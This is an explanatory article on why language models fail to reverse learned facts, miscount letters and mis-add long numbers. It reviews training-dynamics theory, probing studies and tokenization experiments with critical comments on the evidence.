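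Navarro and Wasserman removed much of this help and made reversal a disadvantage. Participants saw a picture and chose which of two others went with it. On some trials, the wrong option was a picture whose correct match on other trials was the one now shown, so anyone who had reversed that association would tend to choose it. One group, which learned only one-way associations, chose correctly on 54% of these trials and 71% of trials without such an option. When a one-second gap separated the first picture from the options, the figures were 58% and 75%. In an earlier version of the task, four pigeons showed no such difference.

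The participants made nearly the opposite error to the models'. They reversed associations that held in only one direction, even though the task repeatedly marked them wrong for it. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues note that this habit can be a logical fallacy, because even if A is always followed by B, seeing B does not establish that A came first. Reversing happens to give the right result for names and unique descriptions, where the models failed.

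## Why learning one direction does not teach the other

A plain table of scores is enough to reproduce the reversal curse. Let W[a,b] be a model's score for token b coming directly after token a. The model turns the scores in row a into probabilities with the formula

p(b | a) = exp(W[a,b]) / Σₓ exp(W[a,x])

where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. Suppose that the vocabulary has four tokens, including "Brandt", for the invented composer, and "Harbour", for her opera, and that every score starts at zero. Each token then has a probability of 0.25 after any other.

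Training on the text "Brandt Harbour" gives the penalty −log p(Harbour | Brandt), which contains only the scores in Brandt's row. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each score in the direction that lowers the penalty, in proportion to how strongly the penalty depends on it. With a learning rate of 1, the first step adds 0.75 to W[Brandt, Harbour] and subtracts 0.25 from each of the other three scores in the row. This raises the probability of "Harbour" after "Brandt" from 0.25 to about 0.48, and a second step raises it to about 0.65. The penalty doesn't contain W[Harbour, Brandt] or any other score in Harbour's row, so the probability of "Brandt" after "Harbour" stays at 0.25 however many steps are taken.

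### From the table to a transformer

A real language model computes the score for each pair of tokens from vectors and matrices that many tokens share, rather than storing each score separately, so training on one pair can change the score of another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, examined whether this sharing helps a model learn the reverse direction.

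Their simplest model gives each token a fixed random vector. If a has the vector x and b has the vector y, the score for b after a is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix that training adjusts. A training step on "a b" mostly adds a multiple of xyᵀ to Θ. This raises the forward score in proportion to (x·x)(y·y), which is about 1, and the reverse score, for a after b, in proportion to (x·y)². Random vectors with 1,000 entries are nearly perpendicular, and (x·y)² averages about 0.001, so the reverse score rises only about a thousandth as much. If each token's vector instead had a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, the reverse score would not change, and Θ would be the table W.

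Zhu and colleagues proved a bound for the whole course of training. Let L(t) be the training penalty at time t, and R(t) the penalty on a pair that the model has seen in one order only and must now predict in the other. With high probability,

R(t) / R(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

where ε can be as small as one likes if the vectors are long enough. With ε = 0.01, a millionfold drop in the training penalty leaves the reverse penalty at 87% of its starting value or more. The bound holds even though the model sees all the other pairs in both orders, and so has plenty of evidence that pairs can be reversed.

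They proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer that reads three-token sentences, each made up of an entity, a relation and another entity. The probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while that of the reverse answer never rises above chance. This proof is less informative than it looks, because in the simplified transformer the last token before the answer, which is the relation, cannot attend to itself. The prediction therefore depends only on the entity, so the model again reduces to the table and could not use an inverse relation even if it had learned one.

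Their experiment avoids this weakness. They trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but when tested on the 60 pairs in the other order, it did no better than a uniform guess.

A training penalty that treated both orders alike would remove the asymmetry, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained that way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John".

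### What the competing explanations predict

Researchers have suggested several causes for the failure in larger models. They aren't mutually exclusive, but they predict different remedies.

| Suggested cause | What should remove the failure |
|---|---|
| The model has not learned that "son" is the inverse of "father" | Enough examples of how the two relations correspond |
| The training text gives the fact in one order | The same fact in the other order |
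| The model represents an entity differently as subject and as object | One representation for both roles, even with left-to-right training |
| The training task never requires the name given the description | A task that does require it, even if the text keeps its order |

### Word order and the meaning of relations

Reversing a question often changes both the relation and the order of the names. Suppose that a model has learned "Adam is the father of Ben". To complete "Ben is the son of", it has to use "son" as the inverse of "father" and also retrieve "Adam" from "Ben". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the Zhu who led the 2024 analysis) separated these two changes in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. "Who is the son of Adam?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the trained order, from Adam to Ben, while "Who is the father of Ben?" uses the trained relation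 but reverses the order.

Researchers trained small models from scratch on generated text about families with invented names. Accuracy peaked above 95% on questions that required the inverse relation in the trained order, but it was far lower on questions in the opposite order. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse word to learn. Ignorance of what the relations mean therefore can't be the main cause, at least in these models.

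The text also gave people's jobs in both orders, as "chef is the job of A" and "A's job is chef". For jobs, the gap between the two kinds of question nearly disappeared. This supports adding reversed text to the training data as a remedy, but the model has then trained on the direction it is tested on, so it may not have learned to reverse anything. In the experiments of Berglund and colleagues and in the 2024 analysis, training on other facts in both orders was not enough for models to reverse a fact they had seen in only one.

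### One entity with two representations

Word order explains less of the failure than these results suggest, because an ordinary left-to-right transformer can sometimes learn to reverse facts it has seen in only one order. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave each entity a single vector instead of a name made of tokens. They trained models on facts about most entities in both directions and facts about the rest in only one. They then scored the missing direction by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a right answer ranked first, 0.5 for one ranked second, and so on. With 50,000 entities to learn the rule from, models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.944 and 0.951. They picked the best point in each training run by its test score, which inflates the results, but guessing would score close to zero.

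The 2024 experiment also used one token per entity and found no reversal. Wang and Sun used far more entities and trained for three million steps, but neither study shows which difference changed the result.

When Wang and Sun gave the entities two-token names, with each token shared by ten entities, standard models scored 0.0%. They suggest two reasons, both versions of what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, which is how a brain or network combines scattered pieces of information into one concept. One reason is that the model represents the same entity inconsistently. It builds one representation of Mary Stone in its lower layers when it reads her name and another in its upper layers when it is about to write it. Ordinary training does not force the two to match, so what the model learns about Mary Stone as an answer may be unavailable when she is the subject of a question.

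The other reason is entanglement, in which learning about one entity disturbs what the model has stored about another. Let α and β be the internal activations that two names produce, let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the penalty for the two entities' representations, and let η be the learning rate. In a simplified layer, one training step changes the first representation by

−η(α·α)g₁ − η(α·β)g₂

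The second term comes entirely from the other entity and grows with the overlap between the two entities' activations. The activations for two people called Smith would interfere in this way.

Wang and Sun tested both ideas by altering the model. They addressed inconsistency by training it to predict the internal representation of the right entity instead of the tokens of its name. The model then learned to reverse facts, though less well when it was deeper or when more entities shared a name. They addressed entanglement by adding a memory layer that gives each name nearly separate storage, which greatly improved the results. Widening the network to about the same number of parameters helped only a little, so the gain did not come mainly from extra capacity. The memory layer did not help without the change in training, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle.

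These results show that consistent representations can make reversal possible. They are weaker evidence about why an ordinary language model fails, because Wang and Sun had to specify where in the network each entity's representation was, and their memory layer relied on every entity having exactly one name.

### The identity bridge

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the training task the same but added training sentences that seem to contain no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". They call these sentences an identity bridge.

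The idea relies on which weights gradient descent finds when many settings fit the same data. In the one-layer transformer that Ma and colleagues analysed, training tends towards the setting whose weight matrix has the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values). This norm is smaller when the matrix's rows resemble one another.

A two-by-two table shows the effect in simplified form. Suppose that training requires a score of 1 from Alice to Bob, her husband. If the other scores are zero, the nuclear norm is 1. Adding a score of 1 from Bob to Alice raises it to 2, so the solution with the smallest norm leaves out the reverse score. When the identity sentences are included, training also requires a score of 1 from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. The norm is then √5, or about 2.24, without the reverse score. With it, the two rows are identical and the norm is 2, so the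 solution with the smallest norm includes the reverse score.

Ma and colleagues proved that the bridge works in their one-layer model, but they gave "husband" and "wife" exactly opposite vectors, so the model had the inverse relation from the start. The plain bridge failed when they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples. The model never learned to reverse the facts, and it completed "The wife of Bob is" with "Bob" about 60% of the time.

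A reworded bridge worked much better. The training data now included "The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice", along with six copies of each forward fact. The model answered about 50% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on forward facts alone. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on weight decay, a training setting, so the 50% figure partly reflects tuning. Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers to only 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina". The binding account would predict this, although longer names are also harder to reproduce exactly.

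Ma and colleagues say their recipe works without reversed training data, which is literally true because no training sentence leads from Bob's name to Alice's. But a model that works out internally that "Alice's husband" is Bob gets practice going from Bob to Alice, which may be why the rewording mattered.

### Filling in blanks

Ordinary training on "A is B" never requires a model to predict A from B. Masked training does, because it hides random tokens and has the model fill them in from the words on both sides. When A is hidden, the model sees "___ is B" and must supply A. Diffusion language models also write by filling in blanks, starting with a whole row of them and working over several rounds, in any order.

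Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that masking alone does not explain why these models reverse facts better. Training teaches the model to fill in "___ is B", but the reversed question is "B is ___", and the model could in principle learn one without the other.

Jeon and colleagues analysed a one-layer model in which B adds α × Y[A,B] to the score for A in the blank. Y[A,B] measures how strongly B predicts A, and α is the attention weight from the blank to B. In most current designs, a token's position affects only α, so training on "___ is B" raises the same Y[A,B] that the model uses for "B is ___". They prove that, as in the table, left-to-right training on the two-token text "A B" makes the probability of B after A approach 1 but leaves the probability of A after B at one divided by the vocabulary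 size.

One way to test this theory is to change how the model encodes position. Some older designs add position to the token's own vector, so B's contribution varies with its position, and less of what the model learns in one order should carry over to the other. Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on ten-token sequences in one order, changing only the encoding. All the models scored above 98% in that order. In reverse, the model with the older encoding scored 11.5%, and the model with RoPE, the standard encoding in current models, scored 43.1%. The model with ALiBi, which only adds an amount to the attention score according to distance, scored 99.8%, while a left-to-right model scored zero.

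The advantage also appears in full-sized models. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on facts in one direction. When tested in the reverse direction on questions about parents and children, these models answered between 43.7% and 54.0% correctly, while three left-to-right models answered between 0.5% and 15.9% correctly. One of the left-to-right models, Qwen-3.5-4B, is a reasoning model, but the test limited its output to 32 tokens, too few for a long chain of thought. Internal measurements of the diffusion models also fit the theory, although the proofs cover only one layer.

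### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers questions in both directions might have stored a single fact that it can retrieve in either direction, or it might have stored the fact twice. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to find out which in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They call the first entity in the training sentence the source. In "femp are more dangerous than glon", a sentence from one of their datasets, femp is the source and the answer to the reversed question.

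Coda-Forno and colleagues compared ordinary next-token training with two kinds of masked training. In one, a model that reads in both directions fills in blanks in a sentence. In the other, masked fine-tuning, a left-to-right model reads a copy of the sentence with blanks and then learns to write out the whole sentence. In all the datasets, many facts appeared in both directions during training, and the test used facts that had appeared in only one. Models trained on next-token prediction scored close to zero on every dataset. The table gives reversal accuracy for the three datasets on which they could also run a version that never hid the source.

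| Dataset | Blank-filling model | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column is the clearest evidence that the training task matters. The models still had both entities in view, and they still learned to fill in other words, but they could not answer a single reversed question. In masked fine-tuning, the model did still write the source when it wrote out the sentence, but it could copy it from the text before. What it lacked was practice at producing the source without seeing it. (The difference between the two middle columns says less about the methods, because on the nonsense words and the celebrities the blank-filling model was the small, older BERT-Large and the other was Gemma-3 4B.)

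On the simple symbols, the blank-filling model succeeded reliably only if training hid both the source and the other entity. This result fits poorly with the one-layer theory of diffusion models, in which practice at predicting the source should carry over by itself.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also checked that the successful models had not merely learned that two words go together. A model that had learned only this association would complete "glon are more dangerous than ___" with "femp", which is false, but the successful models never gave that answer.

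To see how the models stored the facts, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded the activations just before a model answers. For 20 facts, they compared the activations for each fact with those for its reverse and for other facts. In both kinds of model, the activations for a fact were far from those for its reverse. They then subtracted the reverse's activations from the fact's, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the result from the difference between two separate facts. After masked fine-tuning, the probe could not tell a reversal from a switch to an unrelated fact. In the blank-filling model, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same source. They conclude that both kinds of model probably store the two directions as separate entries.

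The distances are weak support for this, because a model about to output "femp" and one about to output "glon" should have different activations even if both draw on one stored fact. The probe is a better test, since a shared fact might leave some regular relation between the two directions. But it can detect only linear relations, and Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear one may exist. They also describe the internal organisation inconsistently. Their distance measurements suggest that masked fine-tuning groups facts by source more strongly, but in their conclusion they attribute the stronger grouping to the blank-filling model.

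Separate entries would fit the one-layer theory well. There, the forward question uses Y[B,A], the reversed question uses Y[A,B], and masked training raises both. The model answers both questions correctly because it was trained on both predictions, and it never has to derive one from the other.

### Knowledge that works only in the context

Zhu and colleagues (2024), like Berglund and colleagues, found no reversal curse when the fact was in the prompt. In the 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, when models trained on enough examples read that A is the father of B, they correctly completed "B is the son of" more than 95% of the time, though the people named had never appeared in training. Some of this accuracy may come from simple matching, since the prompt names so few people.

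In two papers from 2025, Lampinen and colleagues treated this difference between context and weights as a general problem, known as latent generalization. Coda-Forno and colleagues take those papers as their starting point. The reversal curse is a clear example of the problem. One of the two papers, *Latent learning*, proposes episodic memory as a complement to learning in the weights. A system that can retrieve the original sentence puts the fact back into the context, where the model can reverse it.

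Other inferences fail in the same way. If the one-layer transformer in the 2024 analysis learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate texts, it does not learn to go directly from A to C, but it can get there by writing down B first. Writing down an intermediate step doesn't help with a reversed question, because the step the model needs is the name it can't recall.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model can fail even in the forward direction. They trained a blank-filling model on sentences of the form "A > B" in which B was never hidden. The model constantly used B to predict the other words. When they gave it "A > ___", which has the same order as the training sentences, it never filled the blank with B.

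## Why models miscount letters

Models miscount letters partly because they receive text as token numbers instead of letters. This is the usual explanation, but it is incomplete. Models often have more information about a word's letters than their answers reflect, and they also miscount things that tokenization does not hide.

### Finding, counting and locating letters

Questions about letters can involve quite different tasks. A model may have to spell "unbelievable" by writing its letters in order, say only whether the word contains an e, count the e's (three), or give the position of the first e (the fourth letter).

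The easiest letter task for current models is telling whether a word contains a given letter. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. With four worked examples in the prompt, every model with at least 20 billion parameters was right at least 96.8% of the time on English words, while the smallest model was right 77.5% of the time.

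In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) compared counting characters in a string with giving a character's position. They asked seven models about 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. The models had to reply with only a number, and positions were counted from 0.

| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
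| Count the different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Position of the first occurrence | e in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Position of the last occurrence | n in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

Numbering positions from 0 may have lowered the models' scores on position questions, because a model that located the letter could still have counted from 1 by default.

The 77.3% for counting probably overstates the models' ability, because most letters in a short word occur only once and a model that always answered "1" would often be right. In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) asked eight models how many times each letter occurs in each of 10,000 words, and found that errors rose sharply when a letter occurred more than once. GPT-4o miscounted at least one letter in 17% of the words, and four models with 7 to 11 billion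 parameters did so in 63% to 74%. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise letters but not count them.

Models almost always fail to locate text by character position in long documents. Larni and colleagues gave models documents of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and asked for the text between them. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, got 6.75% right when given four worked examples. A person would probably also lose count in two thousand characters, so this failure does not clearly separate models from human readers.

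### What a model could work out from tokens

Tokens do not make counting impossible. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, gives a short proof. Let #ₐ(x) be the number of times the character a occurs in the text x, and let z₁ to zₙ be the pieces of text that the tokens stand for. Then

#ₐ(z₁z₂…zₙ) = #ₐ(z₁) + #ₐ(z₂) + … + #ₐ(zₙ)

because every occurrence of the character lies inside exactly one token. For example, GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "unbelievable" into "un", "bel" and "ievable". These contain 0, 1 and 2 e's, which makes 3. The vocabulary is finite, so a model could store how many e's each token has and add up the stored numbers. The proof leaves open whether any trained model does this.

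Giving a letter's position takes more information than a stored count of that letter. The model also needs the length of each token and the order of its letters. In "unbelievable", the last token with an e is "ievable". Its last e is six places after its first letter, and the earlier tokens have five letters in total, so the e is at position 5 + 6 = 11, counting from 0. The extra information needed may be why positions are harder than counts.

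### Learning to spell without seeing letters

A model would have to learn these facts about its tokens from text. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, tested how much models learn. They took the vector that a model looks up for each token, before any layer has processed it, and trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet to predict whether the token contained that letter. Half of the tokens in each test contained the letter. They kept forms of the same word, such as "employ" and "employs", together in either the training set or the test set, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising a related word.

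The probes scored highest on GPT-J, with 93.7 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed letters and false alarms. Probes trained on random vectors scored 48.4, about what guessing would give. The probes for GPT-2 scored 84.3, and those for a multilingual model also did much better than their control on tokens in Cyrillic, Arabic and Devanagari script.

Some of this knowledge comes from grammar. About 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a model that has learned which words are adverbs has learned something about their spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald trained another probe on grammatical features alone. It did much better than the control, but not well enough to account for everything the models had learned.

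Inconsistent tokenization probably also helps models learn which letters a word contains. A word may be one token after a space and several tokens elsewhere, and both versions appear in similar sentences. Relating the whole word to its pieces therefore helps a model predict text, and some of those pieces are single letters. In an experiment with simpler word vectors, Kaushal and Mahowald found that making the tokenization more variable affected how much information about letters could be recovered from the vectors.

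Models probably don't learn spellings mainly from texts that write common words out, as in "t h e". If they did, the probe should do best on frequent tokens, but if anything it did slightly better on rare ones. Alphabetical lists can't explain much either, because they make second letters much less obvious than first letters. The probe found 94.5% of second letters, almost as many as the 95.2% of first letters.

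A probe that detects an e does not show that the model has stored how many e's there are. Kaushal and Mahowald found some information about letter order, since another probe could often detect whether one token's text was part of another's ("ome" is part of "some"). It scored 86.6, but its control scored 70.0, so the evidence is weaker than for single letters.

### Do errors follow the tokens?

If tokens cause the errors, accuracy should depend on how the tokenizer splits a word. Larni and colleagues asked models how many letters various words had, without giving worked examples. When the models answered without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for one-token English words (43 of 44) to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With written reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%.

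Words with six or more tokens are also long, and the letters in long words are harder to count whatever the tokenizer does, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. If the only problem were that tokens hide letters, a word in one token should be harder than a word of the same length split into several. The figures don't separate the effect of tokenization from that of length, because Larni and colleagues grouped the words by number of tokens but not also by length.

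Their comparison with random strings is more informative. For each English word, they generated a string of random letters of the same length. Tokenizers split the random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for the English words, so each token hides fewer letters. The models often did better on the random strings, even though these were unfamiliar. Given four worked examples, Qwen3.5-9B gave the correct length for 97% of the random strings but only 79% of the English words.

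Larni and colleagues made 197 such comparisons between English and random text, across models, tasks and settings. Random text was significantly easier in 23 and English in 2, and the other 172 showed no significant difference. Some models scored close to 100% on both, which left little room for a difference. But on word length, the smallest model did better on English (75.5%) than on random strings (64%). Overall, long tokens seem to make letters harder to count, at least for some models.

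Uzan and Pinter measured the correlation between a model's accuracy and properties of the word. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means that accuracy falls in a perfectly linear way as the property increases. For counting one letter, the average correlation was −0.307 with the number of times the letter occurred, −0.209 with the length of the word, and only −0.048 with the number of tokens. For GPT-4o, the correlation with the number of tokens was almost zero. Fu and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o's errors had a correlation of 0.50 with the number of repeated letters in the word and 0.19 with the number of tokens.

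These results contradict SyntaxBench less directly than they seem to. Uzan and Pinter's strings had at most ten characters, so few of them can have had many tokens, and a narrow range of token counts tends to lower a correlation. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how many letters are hidden. Letters per token is a better one, but its average correlation with accuracy was −0.136, less than half as strong as the correlation for the number of occurrences.

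The way the tokenizer splits a word seems to matter more when the model has to give a letter's position. The best predictor of GPT-4o's accuracy was the length of the token that contained the letter, with correlations of −0.245 for the first occurrence and −0.259 for the last. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because a longer token has more places where the letter could be. In several weaker models, accuracy depended more on what the correct position was. GPT-3.5-turbo and two others did much better when the last occurrence was near the end of the word, which suggests that they were guessing late positions.

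Uzan and Pinter also report that different models missed mostly different counting questions but many of the same questions about last positions. To measure the overlap between two models, they divided the number of questions both missed by the number at least one missed. Unlike error consistency, this measure does not correct for chance. Two models that each miss 20% of questions at random would have an overlap of 11%, and two that each miss 80% would have 67%. Most of the models missed between 59% and 84% of the questions about last positions, so much of their overlap on those questions could be due to chance.

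### Splitting words into single letters

A more direct test is to give the model each letter separately. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters of a word, which makes the tokenizer split it up. They also changed the tokenizer's output so that the model received one token per letter. Neither method helped the models in general, and some did worse. Xu and Ma conclude that tokenization does not cause the failure.

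Uzan and Pinter object that such changes make the input longer and unlike anything in training, so the difficulty of reading strange text might cancel the benefit of visible letters. The objection is reasonable, but another experiment by Xu and Ma suggests that the difficulty is small. They spelled out whole film reviews letter by letter and asked models whether each review was positive or negative. The models, which had scored above 90% on the normal text, did only slightly worse. A model can evidently read text split into very unusual tokens. Counting requires more accurate reading, though, because one missed letter makes the count wrong, while a model can misread half the words in a review and still classify it correctly.

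Written reasoning was much more effective. GPT-4o counted a letter correctly in 82.4% of words, and came close to 100% on all of Xu and Ma's tasks when it reasoned first. Reasoning lets a model spell out the word and keep a running total. Since visible letters alone did not help, the running total may be more important. Without it, the model has to count all the occurrences in a single pass through its layers.

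Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 on letter-counting examples that included reasoning. Its accuracy on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its accuracy fell from 74.6% to 64.4% on word length and from 57.8% to 35.0% on the number of different letters. If the training had given the model better general access to the letters, all three scores should have risen. Models specialised in programming could write a correct program to count letters but failed when asked for the answer directly.

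Reasoning does not always help models with letter-level tasks. In SyntaxBench, Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning and four worked examples gave the right length for all 400 strings. But reasoning lowered its accuracy at identifying palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%, mostly because the model rejected more real palindromes.

A model that reads bytes would be a fairer test than a token model suddenly given single letters, because the byte model normally reads single letters. Larni and colleagues mention two tokenization-free models, ByT5 and CANINE, as more robust on character-level tasks, but Kaushal and Mahowald cite studies in which adding information about characters did not improve tasks where one would expect it to. A byte model does not have to learn which letters each token contains, but it still has to add up the occurrences in a fixed number of layers. One could separate the two problems by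 training a byte model and a token model on the same text and testing both on finding and counting letters. If tokens were the main obstacle to counting, the byte model should count far better.

### A count that does not reach the answer

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for the letter count inside Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used 10,000 questions whose answers were 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The models had to give the count as the next token, and most scored close to chance. The Gemma and Qwen base models nearly always answered "1", and the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers. Versions trained to follow instructions scored around 40%, mostly by alternating between "1" and "2".

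Mistral-7B scored 71.7% on Uzan and Pinter's counting task, possibly because always answering "1" would often be correct for ordinary short words. Its accuracy fell steeply as the number of occurrences rose.

Datta and colleagues then trained a separate probe for each letter to read its count from the model's activations. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers on words outside their training data. The count was readable even when the model then answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy dropped below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so some of the information seems to be lost by that point.

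The probes' task was easier than the model's. A probe for the letter r always counts r's, while the model has to pick out whichever letter is named in the question. The probes may also have relied on related information such as word length. A word with three e's is usually longer than a word with one, so a probe could do better than chance from length alone. Datta and colleagues did not train probes on scrambled labels for comparison, because they considered it enough to test on new words. That test rules out memorised answers but not clues such as length, which also work on new words.

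Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the answer goes wrong. This method applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, showing roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. They tracked the gap in probability between the model's eventual wrong answer and the right one. The final layer widened this gap by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7 in Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the effect in Llama came from the layer's feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately, while in Qwen attention also contributed. They conclude that the last layers suppress the right answer in favour of a default such as "1".

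The evidence that the count is present is stronger than the evidence that later layers suppress it. Datta and colleagues ran this analysis on about 100 questions that the model had got wrong, so the wrong answer was bound to end up more probable than the right one. The gap between them also widens if the wrong answer gains probability while the right answer loses none. Activation patching gave some further support for suppression, because one attention head in Qwen's final layer consistently pushed against the right answer. But patching found no head that specialised in carrying letter information from the word to the answer. That information seems to travel through many heads, each with a small effect, which could make the final count unreliable without any suppression.

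### Counting words that the model can see

Some small models also miscount whole tokens, which suggests that tokenization isn't the main reason models miscount letters. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026), five small Llama and Qwen models had to count how often "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen models correctly answered 10, but when a banana replaced one of the apples in the middle of the list, one still answered 10 and the other answered 8 instead of 9. Each "apple" was exactly one token, so letters hidden inside tokens can't explain any of these errors.

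As in the letter studies, the count could be predicted from the activations. A probe on Llama-3.2-1B did this almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. Venkatesh takes this to mean that the model has the right count and a later part of the model overwrites it. However, the probe's prompts differed only in list length, so the last token's position also changed with the count. The probe may have detected that position rather than a count the model could use in its answer.

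Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to feed-forward networks about 85% to 93% of the way through each model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens showed "12" as the leading number just before the feed-forward network and "8" just after it, although the correct answer, "10", was among the leading candidates. When Venkatesh switched that network off, the model still answered 8 for ten apples and answered 16 for twelve.

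The results for Llama-3.2-3B fit the overwriting theory better. When Venkatesh replaced the network's output with its average over lists of different words, the model counted lists of 9 and 11 apples correctly, but its counts for 10 and 12 were one too high. Separating the apples with commas or line breaks also made this model count ten of them correctly, though neither change adds any information about the number. Venkatesh mostly used a single prompt per condition, so the exact wrong numbers may not mean much.

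Both studies used small models that had to answer immediately. They show that a probe can often read a count that the model fails to give, so missing information about letters is unlikely to be the whole problem. It is still unclear whether a late layer overwrites a finished answer or the model never fully forms one.

### Letters that human readers miss

People also overlook letters. When the psychologist Alice Healy (1976) asked people to read a passage and mark every t, they missed a disproportionate number in the word "the", a result known as the missing-letter effect. Healy took it as evidence that people read very common words as units instead of letter by letter, which seems similar to how a tokenizer gives common strings their own entries.

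But the two kinds of error occur under different conditions. People miss letters in the words they know best. Fu and colleagues found almost no correlation between a word's frequency and the models' errors (−0.05 to 0.02), and the easiest words for models in SyntaxBench were those with one token, which tend to be common. People also make the error while reading running text. Someone checking whether "the" on its own contains a t is unlikely to get it wrong, but models miscount letters even when asked only about a single word.

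Uzan and Pinter call such questions trivial for people but did not test people. They are very likely right about words of ten letters or fewer, at least if people can look at the word for as long as they like. A person who saw the word for only a fraction of a second would be more like a model that has to answer in its next token, and might well miscount a repeated letter too.

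## Errors with digits and numbers

A digit's value depends on its place. The 7 in 7,891 stands for seven thousand, but the 7 in 1,987 stands for seven. Tokenizers often split long numbers without regard to place value, which makes addition harder for a model than it looks to a human reader.

### Where a tokenizer cuts a number

GPT-4's tokenizer has a token for every string of one, two or three digits. It splits longer numbers into groups of three starting from the left, so 23456 becomes 234|56. When people write commas in large numbers, they group the digits from the right, as in 23,456.

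Grouping the digits of 23456 + 7891 in threes from the right gives 23|456 + 7|891, so the two groups added at each step have the same place value. Adding 456 and 891 gives 1,347, so the last group of the answer is 347 and 1 carries over. Then 23 + 7 + 1 = 31, and the answer is 31|347.

Splitting 23456 + 7891 into groups of up to three digits from the left gives 234|56 + 789|1, and the answer is 313|47. Adding 234 to 789 doesn't help, because 234 counts hundreds and 789 counts tens. To get 313, a model has to add 234, the 78 from 789, and a carry of 1. The carry comes from 56 + 91 = 147, and the 91 is split across two tokens. Whether digits are grouped from the left or the right, the model writes the leftmost group first, so it has to include any carry from the later digits before it has written them.

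Tokenizers differ in how they treat digits. According to *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), GPT-3 used plain byte-pair encoding, which gave some three-digit numbers their own token and split others for no obvious reason, while Google's PaLM and the first two generations of Llama used one token per digit. Three-digit tokens have since spread. The Llama 3 tokenizers have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, according to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026), and a user in the 2025 forum thread *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve* describes tokens of up to three digits in OpenAI's models too.

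### The fourth digit

Singh and Strouse tested how digit grouping affects addition in models from March 2023. They wrote 90 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, and put up to eight worked examples before each. They added commas to make the tokenizer group digits from the right. With eight examples, GPT-3.5 got 75.6% of the sums right without commas and 97.8% with them. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 84.4% to 98.9%.

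Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas, which suggests that commas don't help just because people often write large numbers with them. The extra computation from the tokens that separators add doesn't seem to explain the benefit either, because accuracy did not recover, and often fell, when Singh and Strouse used separators to group digits from the left.

On a larger set of 1,300 addition problems, with digits grouped from the left, GPT-3.5 got 844 of 900 right when the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added. When the answer was longer than both numbers, it got only 33 of 400 right.

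The sum worked out above, which has numbers of different lengths, is therefore not the hardest kind for the model. The lengths also differed in 600 of the 900 easier problems, so GPT-3.5 must have got at least 90% of those 600 right. It could apparently add two numbers that did not line up with each other, as long as the answer lined up with one of them.

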